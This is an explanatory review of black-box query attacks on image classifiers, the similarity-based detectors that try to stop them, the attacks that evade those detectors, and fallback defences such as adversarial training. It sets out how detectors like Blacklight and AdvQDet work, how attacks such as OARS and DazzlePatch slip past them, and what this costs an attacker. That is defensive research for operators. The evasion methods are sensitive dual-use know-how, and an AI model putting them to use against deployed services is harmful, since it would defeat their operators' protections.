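# Defences that remain when adversarial attacks evade query-similarity detection

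## Query attacks, similarity detection and the defences that remain

Similarity detection is a defence for image classifiers and other machine-learning models that run as online services. The detector stores past queries and rejects or flags new ones that are too similar to them. Attackers usually send such a service many slightly altered copies of one input and compare the results, so a run of near copies is a sign of an attack. Papers usually call the method stateful defence because it keeps a record of past queries, whereas an ordinary classifier treats each input separately. Since 2023, researchers have published several attacks whose queries mostly go unflagged, so operators who relied on detection need to know which other defences would still stop an attacker.

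### Adversarial examples and the attacker's access

The attacker wants an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. Take a colour photograph of a dog, 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Pictures of this size make up CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 images in ten classes that researchers use for many of their tests. To the classifier the photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker looks for a second list x′, close to the original x, that the classifier labels "cat" although any person would still see a dog. In symbols, with f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to x:

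‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and the bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. Two common norms are the largest change to any single value in the list (the ℓ∞ norm) and straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm). In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) set ε at 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each colour value move by about 13 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Most tests on CIFAR-10 with full access to the model allow only 8 steps. Chen and colleagues allowed more because attacks without that access are harder to carry out.

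The standard terms for an attacker's access come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can only send queries and read the results, as any customer of an online service can. Query-based attacks include score-based attacks, which use the probability the service returns for every class, and hard-label attacks (many papers write "decision-based"), which are used when the service returns only the top label.

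An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Vassilev and colleagues report that stronger attacks have often broken defences that researchers had tested against weak ones. They cite one team that circumvented 13 published defences by tailoring an attack to each.

### Why a query attack sends near copies

Suppose the service returns 0.80 for "dog" and 0.15 for "cat". The difference, 0.65, is the margin. *Dashed Line Defense*, a 2026 paper on protecting score outputs, defines a score-based attack as an attempt to reduce the margin within a fixed perturbation budget and a fixed number of queries. The paper counts the attack as a success once the margin turns negative, because the model then favours another class. A white-box attacker can calculate which pixel changes lower the margin fastest, but a black-box attacker has to find out by trial, adding a faint random pattern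 to the dog picture, submitting it again and checking whether the margin has fallen to 0.64 or risen to 0.66.

There are two common ways to use such comparisons, and Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, set out both. In random search the attacker keeps a change that lowers the margin, discards one that does not, and tries another. In gradient estimation the attacker tries m random patterns u₁ to uₘ around the same picture and averages them, giving each a weight according to its effect on the margin L:

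estimated gradient = (1/m) Σ [L(x + μuᵢ) − L(x)] / μ · uᵢ

Here μ is a small step size. The attacker moves the picture slightly against the estimated direction, pulls it back inside the budget if necessary, and repeats from the new point.

The attacker's queries have to lie close together. The difference between two outputs reveals the local slope only if the two inputs are neighbours, and each step from one candidate picture to the next is also small. A hard-label attacker, who sees only the label and not the score, is worse off because nearly every picture close to a picture of a dog comes back as "dog". The attacker therefore works near the decision boundary, where the label flips, and can use the share of neighbouring points that get each label as a substitute for the score.

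That substitute requires many queries. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) ran the gradient-estimation attack NES on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The median attack took 1,961 queries when the classifier returned scores and 6,447 when it returned only labels. Attacks have since become more efficient, and Vassilev and colleagues say recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. But attacks still send near copies of the same image. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, Li and colleagues found that consecutive queries in three attacks were on average 20 to 380 times closer to each other than random pairs of ordinary images.

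A transfer attack needs few or no trial queries. The attacker trains a separate model for the same task, uses white-box methods to find an adversarial example that fools it, and sends the resulting image to the target. This often works because adversarial examples for one model tend to fool others, even those trained on different data.

Papers often report two measures of an attack's outcome. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack produces a valid adversarial example. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 photographs right and an attack then succeeds on 45 of those 90, the attack success rate is 50% and the robust accuracy is 45%. Both figures depend on ε and on the number of queries the attacker may send, so they are hard to interpret unless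 both values are stated.

### The parts of a similarity detector

Earlier detectors examined each input alone for signs of tampering, and researchers bypassed many of them. Chen and colleagues proposed detecting the process of making an adversarial example instead. Their design has the four parts that nearly every later detector shares: a feature extractor, a query store, a similarity test and an action.

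The feature extractor is a small neural network that turns each picture into 256 numbers. Chen and colleagues trained it so that the distance between a picture's numbers and those of a slightly rotated or shifted copy is small, while two unrelated photographs are at least a set distance apart. They preferred this to comparing raw pixels because a small shift of the whole picture produces a large pixel difference, and because the operator doesn't have to store users' full images. The query store keeps each user's numbers separately for a limited time. The similarity test computes the mean distance from each new query to the 50 nearest entries in that user's store, and the detector flags the query if the mean is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would be flagged if they all arrived as queries in random order. After a flag, the operator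 cancels the user's account, possibly after a random delay to hide which query revealed the attack.

Two ordinary hard-label attacks still succeeded every time against this defence, but they used up accounts as they were detected. NES needed 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 detections, while the Boundary Attack, which walks along the decision boundary, needed 14,720 queries and set off 288. Both averaged one detection for every 51 queries. The detector could hardly have reacted faster, since the test requires 50 earlier queries and the detector can empty its store after each alarm, but the attacker still succeeds if new accounts are cheap.

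Li and colleagues started from the objection that banning an account does little, because attackers on the internet commonly control many fake ones (called Sybil accounts in the literature). They tested the 2019 detector on five attacks, letting the attacker continue after each detection. It flagged less than 2% of the queries, and the attacks succeeded in 78% to 100% of cases. The share is this low because the detector is designed in a way that produces one flag in about 52 queries, which is a little under 2%. This share, called the detection rate, matters more than whether the detector notices the attack at some point, which the 2019 design always did.

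Blacklight keeps one global store for all users and rejects each flagged query without banning the user.

1. Blacklight rounds every colour value to coarse steps of 50 on the scale of 0 to 255. A change of 13 or less usually leaves a value in the same step.
2. It lays the 3,072 values out in a row and slides a window of 20 values along it, one place at a time, which gives 3,053 overlapping windows. It runs each window through a hash function, which produces a short code that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original values. A secret random number goes into each hash, so that outsiders cannot compute the codes themselves.
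3. It keeps the top 50 codes in numerical order as the picture's fingerprint. The choice looks arbitrary from outside, but the same picture always yields the same 50.
4. It compares the fingerprint with all those in the store and flags the query if any earlier one shares more than 25 codes with it.

After rounding, two near copies of the dog picture share most of their windows, and therefore most of their codes. Unrelated pictures share almost no codes, and fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images raised a false alarm. Fingerprints for a million queries take up about two gigabytes, and the operator can clear the store every day or so.

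Blacklight worked very well against ordinary attacks. In a detection test on CIFAR-10, it flagged between 96.4% and 99.6% of the queries in four attacks, starting within about the first six queries. It flagged 68.8% of the queries in a fifth, the Boundary Attack, which starts from a picture of another class, so its early queries look less alike. When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, none of the five attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. The Boundary Attack's failure suggests that a detector can stall an attacker who isn't expecting it without catching every query.

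Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, compared these two systems with two later ones. PIHA is another detector for images, and IIoT-SDA protects a malware classifier for industrial equipment. The four differ as follows:

| Detector | Feature extractor | Query store | Similarity test | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
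| Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector | Neural encoder | Per account | Mean distance to 50 nearest queries | Ban account |
| Blacklight | Hashes of pixel windows | Global | Overlap with nearest fingerprint | Reject query |
| PIHA | Perceptual hash | Global | Distance to nearest hash | Reject query |
| IIoT-SDA | Neural encoder | Per account | Distance to 11 nearest queries | Reject query |

A global store makes extra accounts useless to the attacker, since it matches a near copy to the earlier query regardless of which account sent either one. Rejection also makes false alarms less harmful, because a customer loses one answer but keeps the account. *AdvQDet* (2024) describes a third possible action for another detector with a global store, which is to return the stored answer to the earlier, similar query. The attacker then learns nothing new from the reply.

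False alarms still limit how strict any of these systems can be. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are legitimate queries but nearly identical. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives an upper bound on the detection rate for a broad class of feature extractors. The bound falls as the operator tolerates fewer false alarms, and it is lower where legitimate queries resemble each other more. An operator can always broaden what counts as similar, but the system will then refuse more of its customers' legitimate queries.

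### Three things an attack needs

Researchers have since designed attacks against these detectors, and Feng and colleagues report success rates of almost 100% against all four systems in the table. A detection-evading attack is a query-based attack whose queries mostly go unflagged. How much evasion helps the attacker depends on the other defences in place. Every query-based attack needs three things: the service has to answer the queries, the answers have to carry information about which changes help, and an adversarial example has to exist within the budget.

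Similarity detection rejects near copies of the dog image, so the attacker has no margins to compare. But the classifier itself is as fragile as before, and within 13 steps of the original there is probably still an image of a dog that it classifies as a cat. An attacker who already has that image can get it through. Chen and colleagues say that their method cannot detect transfer attacks, and they recommend pairing it with a defence that can resist them.

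Other defences let the service answer but make its answers less useful to an attacker. Randomised preprocessing makes a new random change to each input, such as adding noise or cropping, before the model processes it. If this makes the margin vary by 0.05 from one query to the next, a real improvement of 0.01 is hard to detect. The operator can instead alter the probabilities in the answer. Javeri and colleagues do this without randomness. Their method adjusts the probabilities so that the slope an attacker reconstructs from them points the wrong way, while the top label stays the same.

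Researchers disagree about how much protection this gives. Lee and colleagues write that a defender can easily stop score-based attacks by truncating the probabilities or adding noise to them. Javeri and colleagues object that an attacker can repeat queries and average the answers until the noise cancels out, a method known as averaging over randomness. The objection seems right if the noise is independent from query to query and the service keeps answering. But similarity detectors are good at catching repeated queries, so a working detector also protects the random defence, and an attacker who evades the detector may weaken both.

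Adversarial training addresses the third requirement. During training, the developer generates adversarial examples against the current model and trains it to label them correctly. If this succeeds, fewer pictures within the budget around the dog get a wrong label, so a search may fail however many answers the attacker collects. A transfer attack, which does not depend on answers, may fail for the same reason. Vassilev and colleagues note that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, but they count it among the three kinds of mitigation that have proved resilient. The other two are randomised smoothing, which classifies an input by the most likely prediction under random noise, and formal verification. Both can prove, for some inputs, that no adversarial example exists within a given budget.

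Some defences don't fit neatly into this division. A filter that cleans an input before classification can make the attacker's comparisons less reliable and also neutralise a finished adversarial example. *AdvQDet* replies with a stored answer, but this gives the attacker about as little information as a rejection would.

Evading detection restores only the first of the three requirements. The attacker's queries get answers again, but any noise in those answers remains, as do the effects of adversarial training on the model. A defence that can still act after an attacker evades detection is a fallback defence. Most published tests of fallback defences use ordinary query attacks with no detector in place, so their results may not hold for attacks that evade detection. Having to avoid a detector constrains the attacker, who may do worse against the fallback than the published figures imply.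 However, a defence tuned to the query patterns of ordinary attacks may be less effective against unfamiliar ones. Settling this requires testing a detection-evading attack against a fallback defence in the same experiment, which few papers have done.

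## How far similarity detection has been evaded

In 2023, Feng and colleagues evaded all four of the detectors compared earlier. Three newer detectors then resisted the same attack almost completely. A 2026 re-evaluation found weaknesses in all three, but one failed on nearly every image while another still stopped about four in five attacks on the first attempt. How much an operator has to rely on other defences therefore depends on which detector is running.

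### The 2023 attack on four detectors

Feng and colleagues' method, OARS, is an addition to existing query-based attacks. They applied it to two score-based attacks (NES and the Square Attack) and four hard-label attacks (HSJA, QEBA, SurFree and the Boundary Attack). The targets were classifiers for CIFAR-10, ImageNet, CelebaHQ (celebrity faces) and industrial malware. Each test used 100 inputs and allowed up to 100,000 queries, with ε at 0.05 for images and 0.2 for malware.

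Blacklight held all six ordinary attacks to a 0% success rate on all three image collections. With OARS added, at least one attack reached 99% or more on each collection against Blacklight, and likewise against PIHA. In a larger test with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, success rates against Blacklight ranged from 83% to 99%, depending on the attack.

The often-quoted rise in attack success from almost 0% to almost 100% describes Blacklight better than the other detectors. Some ordinary attacks already succeeded against PIHA, in up to 39% of cases. Ordinary SurFree beat IIoT-SDA 91% of the time, and OARS only raised the best result to 100%. Against Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector, which bans accounts, Feng and colleagues ran the ordinary attacks and opened new accounts when needed. These attacks succeeded in 98% to 100% of cases and used between 2 and 21 accounts.

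Even with OARS, HSJA and QEBA each succeeded only half the time against Blacklight on ImageNet. Both were targeted attacks in these tests, meaning that the attacker wanted one particular wrong label. SurFree, which accepts any wrong label, succeeded in 93% of cases under the same conditions.

Later work supports the main result. *AdvQDet* repeated the OARS attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found success rates of 37% to 100% against Blacklight and 39% to 100% against PIHA. In *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), Blacklight missed 97.4% of queries and PIHA missed 98.7% when NES with OARS attacked an ImageNet classifier.

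Feng and colleagues also tried to repair Blacklight. They first made it flag pairs of queries that were less alike. This raised the false-alarm rate on about a million ordinary images from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When they instead changed the size of the pixel windows and the coarseness of the rounding, holding false alarms at 0.2%, every attack succeeded about 80% of the time or more. When they replaced the fingerprint with either of two established image hashes, NES with OARS still succeeded 99% and 96% of the time.

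Running two detectors together helped only a little. Feng and colleagues combined Blacklight with PIHA on CIFAR-10, and the six OARS attacks succeeded in 63% to 95% of cases. For five of the six, the success rate was one to nine percentage points lower than against the better single detector for that attack. For Square, it was two points higher. With 100 images, differences of this size could be due to chance, and the pair raises more false alarms than a single detector.

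They also considered having the service return a random label or noisy scores instead of a refusal, because a refusal reveals something about the detector's rule. But they expect that an attacker could recognise random answers statistically, and a customer who sends the same picture twice might get a wrong label.

The attacks cost little. NES needs about 900 queries to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, and about 1,500 when it uses OARS to evade Blacklight. Large online services charge $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so the roughly 600 extra queries cost less than a dollar. The largest extra cost was about $18, for HSJA on ImageNet. These figures are averages over successful attacks only, so an attacker who fails half the time pays more per success.

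There is less evidence outside images. Blacklight cut the success rate of TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, from 100% to 0% on a film-review classifier. A first adaptation of OARS brought the rate back to 78% but altered a fifth of the words on average, which a reader may well notice.

### Three detectors built in reply

Blacklight and PIHA judge a query by its single closest predecessor. Query Provenance Analysis, or QPA, considers the whole series of queries to which the new one belongs. It links each query to the most similar earlier one, provided that they are similar enough, and gives the link a weight equal to the share of fingerprint codes that the two have in common. Linked queries form a graph G, and QPA adds up the weights of all its links:

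score(G) = Σ w(e), over every link e in G

If an attacker sent 101 queries, each sharing 40% of its codes with the one before, Blacklight would flag none of them because its limit is 50%. The graph's score, however, would reach 40. A query with no links scores zero, as did 84% of legitimate queries in Li, Zhang and colleagues' data. A statistical test picks out graphs with unusually high scores, and a small neural network then examines their shape to remove false alarms. Without that network, the false alarm rate averaged 5.29% in a test with HSJA.

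QPA reduced the average success rate of OARS to 4.08% across six attacks and four image collections. The highest success rate was 20%, for the Square attack on CIFAR-10. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that some images become adversarial examples within ten queries. QPA examines only graphs with more than 15 queries, so a fast attack can finish before QPA checks it.

AdvQDet still compares pairs of pictures, but with a feature extractor that is harder to mislead. It starts from the image encoder of CLIP, a large network trained on pictures and captions, which turns each picture into 512 numbers. *AdvQDet* describes further training on pairs of altered copies of the same photograph, which teaches the encoder to give both copies nearly the same numbers. Some copies are cropped or recoloured, and others carry adversarial changes computed to push the pair's numbers apart. This applies adversarial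 training to the detector, not the classifier. AdvQDet flagged the six OARS attacks after about three queries on average and held them all to a 0% success rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

GWAD, the detector that Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed, ignores how much two pictures resemble each other. It studies the changes from one query to the next. An attacker who estimates a gradient with HSJA sends x + μu₁, x + μu₂, x + μu₃ and so on, where each u is a random pattern. The first change is μ(u₂ − u₁) and the second is μ(u₃ − u₂). In thousands of dimensions, random patterns of this kind are almost exactly perpendicular and equally long, so the cosine of the angle between the two changes is

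cos θ ≈ −‖u‖² / (√2‖u‖ · √2‖u‖) = −½

which is an angle of 120 degrees. NES tries each pattern and then its opposite, and the same calculation gives 135 degrees. Unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs also average close to −½, but their values scatter widely. GWAD therefore collects the values from up to 256 queries into a histogram and has a small neural network decide whether an attack produced it.

The weak point is the network's training data. According to the supplement to *Mind the Gap*, the examples came from six attacks, not including Square. All the tests used ℓ2 limits. The network might classify a new attack with a different pattern of changes as ordinary traffic.

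### The 2026 re-evaluation

Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tested all three detectors with no other defence in place, using ℓ∞ budgets and a service that returns scores. Each detector protected a classifier like the one in its original paper. The tests used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for GWAD and 200 ImageNet images each for QPA and AdvQDet.

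They first confirmed that OARS no longer works well. It never succeeded against AdvQDet, which flagged 99.57% of its queries, and four restarts made no difference. Against QPA it succeeded on 4% of images, or 7% after four restarts. Ali and colleagues say the papers for all three detectors report 0% success for OARS, but QPA's paper reports an average of 4.08%, which is fairly close to the retest result.

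GWAD failed against an unmodified Square Attack. With ε at 0.05, the attack succeeded on more than 99% of images and GWAD flagged 0.7% of the queries. With ε at 0.01, less than three steps on the 0-to-255 scale, the attack still succeeded on 63.8%. Almost all of those images also met the ℓ2 limit that GWAD's designers used, so the change of norm does not explain the failure. A shorter histogram of 16 queries raised the detection rate to between 36% and 42% but hardly reduced the attack's success.

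Ali and colleagues designed an attack called DazzlePatch to evade detection by QPA and AdvQDet, and allowed it 700 queries per run. A restart is a new run from a different random starting point after the detector has cleared its history. The success rates are cumulative, so an image counts as a success once any run has succeeded on it.

| Detector | Attack | Largest ε used | Runs | Attack success rate | Detection rate |
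|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWAD | Square | 0.01 | 1 | 63.8% | 8.7% |
| GWAD | Square | 0.05 | 1 | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| QPA | DazzlePatch | 0.05 | 1 | 34.5% | 2.6% |
| QPA | DazzlePatch | 0.05 | 5 | 54.5% | 3.5% |
| QPA | DazzlePatch | 0.07 | 10 | 77.0% | 2.9% |
| QPA | DazzlePatch | 0.09 | 15 | 87.5% | 2.6% |
| AdvQDet | DazzlePatch | 0.05 | 1 | 21.0% | 40.6% |
| AdvQDet | DazzlePatch | 0.05 | 10 | 39.0% | 54.7% |
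| AdvQDet | DazzlePatch | 0.07 | 16 | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| AdvQDet | DazzlePatch | 0.09 | 22 | 75.5% | 53.0% |

The abstract and introduction emphasise the higher figures, which depend heavily on larger budgets and repeated runs. Ali and colleagues' supplement lists every run. Against AdvQDet, the first run beat 42 of the 200 images, and nine more at the same budget added 36, with the tenth run gaining only one. Ali and colleagues then raised the budget, ε, to 0.07 (about 18 steps), and the next run gained 14. The first run at 0.09 (about 23 steps) gained another 20. Of the 151 images eventually beaten, 73 were beaten only after the budget exceeded 0.05, the value for which AdvQDet was tested. Against QPA, 66 of the 175 successes also came at the larger budgets.

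Ali and colleagues defend the larger budgets on the grounds that other work has used them and that the objects remain easy to recognise. This is a fair reason to test them, but a person may notice a change of 23 steps even when the object is still recognisable. An operator who cares about inconspicuous changes should give most weight to the results at 0.05. At that budget, attacks succeeded against AdvQDet on 21% of images in one run and 39% in ten. With only 200 images, the 21% figure could easily be off by five or six percentage points either way.

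QPA has another problem that has little to do with evasion. An ordinary Square Attack under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 succeeded on 32.5% of images in one run, even though QPA flagged 98.1% of its queries. If each run used all 700 queries, only about 13 went unflagged, which was evidently enough for the attack to succeed on many images. Under ℓ2 budgets, which QPA's designers had used for Square, the same attack succeeded on only 1%. A more aggressive setting of Square succeeded on 59.5% in one run and 96% after 14 restarts and two budget increases, which is better than DazzlePatch did. It was also easier to notice than DazzlePatch, as QPA flagged between 10% and 20% of its queries.

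AdvQDet's early response protects it against most of these short attacks. The aggressive version of Square succeeded on 14% of images in one run, and the detector flagged 99.7% of its queries, all but about two out of 700. DazzlePatch did better because more than half its queries went undetected in that first run.

### Why a stricter threshold does not settle it

Detection and false alarms depend on the same threshold. Let d be the distance from a new query to its nearest stored neighbour, and let the detector flag the query when d is below a threshold t. Then

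detection rate = P(d < t, for attack queries)

false-alarm rate = P(d < t, for legitimate queries)

Raising t increases both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. If attack queries all lie closer to their neighbours than legitimate ones do, the operator can set t between the two groups and get a high detection rate with almost no false alarms. A detection-evading attack spaces its queries farther apart, so the two groups overlap and no value of t separates them. This trade-off underlies Hooda and colleagues' upper bound on the detection rate. Under Blacklight's stricter setting, false alarms more than quadrupled, yet the attacks still succeeded most of the time.

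A better signal can improve the trade-off between catching attacks and flagging legitimate queries. Li, Zhang and colleagues sent frames from 100 videos of faces to three detectors, treating each frame as a legitimate query. Blacklight wrongly flagged 31.68% of the frames, PIHA 23.66% and QPA 0.23%. Successive frames closely resemble each other, but they form several loose groups, whereas an attack produces one dense cluster. QPA's graph can distinguish these patterns, although DazzlePatch later evaded it with few queries flagged.

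AdvQDet's resistance comes with false alarms on some kinds of image. Its original paper reports no false-alarm rate, so Ali and colleagues used German traffic signs to measure how often an image of one class triggered an alarm by matching an image of another. They tested 200 images of each sign. At AdvQDet's threshold for this collection, a similarity of 0.95, the detector wrongly flagged 72.6% of the 80 km/h signs and 31.8% of the 30 km/h signs, but only 0.5% of the stop signs. At the looser threshold of 0.90, which AdvQDet uses for larger photographs, the rates rose to 99.5%, 90.7% and 16.4% respectively.

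The errors matter more because AdvQDet responds to a matched query with the stored answer to the earlier one. A driver-assistance system that submits an image of an 80 km/h sign could receive the label of an earlier 60 km/h sign, a misclassification that requires no attacker. AdvQDet's robustness training probably contributes, since it teaches the encoder to disregard small differences, and the two signs differ only in one digit.

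Traffic signs are a difficult case, but AdvQDet raised false alarms on other images too. At the 0.90 threshold it uses for ImageNet, it wrongly flagged 58% of 50 great white shark images and 6% of 50 lemon images. At the same threshold, it flagged 97.5% of photographs of basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, because they matched non-cancerous images. Ali and colleagues suggest that retraining the detector on such collections might reduce these errors. Until someone shows that it does, AdvQDet suits services whose categories look clearly different.

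### Signals beyond pairwise resemblance

Lee and colleagues published a detector in June 2026 that addresses the weakness by tracking how the returned probabilities (soft labels) change over time. They also look for a more reliable similarity measure. Fast detectors only approximate the distance their designers intend, for example by counting shared codes. An attacker can exploit a pair of pictures that are close by the intended distance but far apart by the approximation. Lee and colleagues found such pairs for Blacklight with little probing of the detector.

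If the approximation is robust, two queries appear different to the detector only when they really are different. On this reasoning, an attacker would have to add visible noise to evade detection. That would be a substantial gain for the defence, but it would not necessarily make the final adversarial example more visible, because the perturbation budget applies to that image and not to the queries that led to it. In Ali and colleagues' tests, for instance, only the final image had to stay within ε.

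MalProtect, a defence for malware classifiers that Rashid and Such published in 2023, uses signals other than similarity. Such signals could help malware detection, since ordinary SurFree often beat the similarity-based IIoT-SDA. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Ali and colleagues tested MalProtect, so their results don't show how well it resists a detection-evading attack.

### How complete the bypass is, and what it costs

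Attackers can bypass the four older detectors almost completely, for a few dollars in most cases. GWAD is no safer against an attacker who uses Square. QPA and AdvQDet protect partially at the budget of 0.05, AdvQDet clearly more than QPA. The evidence that these two can be evaded comes from one research group and from services that return scores. Ali and colleagues left hard-label versions of DazzlePatch to future work, and AdvQDet stopped all four hard-label attacks that used OARS. The demonstrated risk to an operator who runs AdvQDet and returns only labels is therefore lower than the headline figure of 75.5% suggests.

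The main obstacle for a persistent attacker would be time, not money. Twenty-two runs of 700 queries come to 15,400 queries for one image, or roughly $15 to $23 at the prices that Feng and colleagues cite. But the attacker has to wait for the detector to clear its history between runs. If the operator cleared it every day, as QPA does, 22 runs would take about three weeks. QPA's designers estimated that an attacker who waits for resets would need 333 days on average. They assumed about 20 queries a day and 6,721 in total, but DazzlePatch can finish in 700 queries with few of them flagged.

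An operator can keep the query history for longer, so that an attacker who waits for it to clear has to wait longer. *AdvQDet* puts the storage for 100 million queries at about 95 gigabytes. A large company could afford that, but a longer history also gives each legitimate picture more chances to match an unrelated one. Adding random cropping to AdvQDet also lowered DazzlePatch's success.

Storing more past queries does not help protect the images that are easiest to attack. When Ali and colleagues ran the standard Square Attack against AdvQDet, it succeeded on 4.5% of images, always with the first query. The detector had no earlier query to compare it with, so stopping these attacks would have required a classifier that was harder to fool.

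## Adversarial training and certified robustness

Adversarial training makes the classifier harder to fool and needs no record of past queries, so it can help even against an attack that succeeds with its first query. Randomised smoothing has a similar aim and needs no such record either. It can also prove, for individual inputs, that no adversarial example exists within a certain distance.

### The training objective

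Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, θ, to reduce a loss on labelled examples. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.80 for the dog photograph, the loss is 0.22. At 0.40, the loss is 0.92.

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each picture with the loss on its worst permitted alteration. With L(θ, x, y) for the loss on a picture x whose correct label is y, the objective is

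min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the loss on the altered copy that the model handles worst, among all copies within the budget ε. The outer minimum chooses the weights that make this worst case as mild as possible on average over the training data. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a white-box attack in every round of training:

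1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and add a random change within the budget to each.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value. Its sign shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss.
3. Shift every value slightly in the direction that increases the loss, and pull back any value that has left the budget.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, typically seven to ten times.
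5. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures, using the original labels.

Each round of training attacks the model's current weights, so the altered pictures change as the model does. The developer also has exact gradients, whereas a black-box attacker has to estimate them from hundreds of queries. The model therefore trains against stronger attacks than it usually faces as an online service.

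TRADES is a widely used variant that keeps a separate term for accuracy on unaltered pictures. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), who introduced it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from a simple division of the errors that a model makes under attack:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right even though an adversarial example exists within the budget. The training loss has a term for each:

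L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. In the second, p(x) is the set of class probabilities the model returns for x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. The developer chooses the weight β.

Suppose there are only two classes and the model gives the dog photograph 0.80 for "dog" and 0.20 for "cat". On the worst altered copy it gives 0.60 and 0.40. The accuracy term is 0.22 and the divergence is 0.09. With β at 1, the total is 0.31, most of it from the accuracy term. With β at 6, a common setting, the total is 0.77 and the divergence accounts for about 70% of it, so training mainly makes the answers steadier. The divergence term doesn't include the correct label, so a model could reduce it to zero by giving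 the same answer to every picture. Only the accuracy term prevents this.

### A ceiling on the attack success rate

Adversarial training limits query attacks whether or not a detector notices them. The argument has four steps:

1. A query attack succeeds on a photograph only if it ends with an adversarial example within the budget.
2. For some photographs the model gives the correct label to every picture within the budget, so there is no adversarial example to find.
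3. The true robust accuracy, R, is the share of test photographs for which this holds.
4. If the model's accuracy without an attack (its clean accuracy) is C, an attack can succeed on at most C − R of all photographs.

Papers usually count success only among photographs that the model classified correctly to begin with, so the ceiling is

highest possible attack success rate = (C − R) / C

Out of 100 photographs, a model with 90% clean accuracy and 70% true robust accuracy gets 10 wrong without any attack and has no adversarial example for 70. The other 20 are the boundary error in TRADES. An attack can succeed on at most those 20, or 22% of the 90 photographs that the model classifies correctly.

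The formula does not depend on the number of queries, the detection rate or whether the attacker sees scores or labels. An attacker who evades a detector completely, waits for it to clear its history and starts again 20 times is still limited to the same 20 photographs, and so is an attacker who uses transfer attacks.

The ceiling applies to a collection of photographs and can mislead about one attacker's chances. An attacker who needs a particular photograph to pass will either find an adversarial example for it or not. But if the attacker can use any of ten photographs, and each has a 22% chance of being vulnerable, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92%. Adversarial training is therefore more useful to an operator whose attackers cannot freely choose their starting image.

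### How the ceiling can fail

The logic is sound, but an operator never knows R. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a test of black-box attacks on robust models, notes that computing robust accuracy exactly is generally intractable, even for a network with a single layer. Researchers instead estimate it by running attacks and counting the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. An attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, so the measured figure can only overstate the true one. If a better attack cut the measured robust accuracy of the model above from 70% to 60%, the ceiling would rise from 22% to 30/90, or 33%.

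Some models look robust only because their gradients mislead the attack. Djilani and colleagues describe earlier work in which training on very small changes had this effect, and attackers got round it by doubling the size of their changes. To reduce this risk, most researchers now measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. One of the four is Square, a score-based query attack that uses no gradients, so misleading gradients cannot stop it. AutoAttack results therefore already reflect one attack of this type.

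The ceiling also holds only for the norm and budget used to measure R. A model trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale learns to ignore small changes across the whole picture. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, on a 0-to-1 scale, would let an attacker shift all three colour values of a single pixel by about 74 steps each. Robust accuracy under the first limit is therefore a poor guide to robust accuracy under the second. An attacker willing to make visible changes is under no limit, although a person looking at the picture might notice.

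Another assumption is that every picture within the perturbation budget still shows what the original showed. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by asking people to label CIFAR-10 pictures that AutoAttack had altered to fool a strong model. They estimate that human accuracy under such attacks levels off near 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer fit their original labels. If so, some of the attacks that still succeed against a very robust model produce pictures that a person would also misread.

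### Hard-label attacks on trained models

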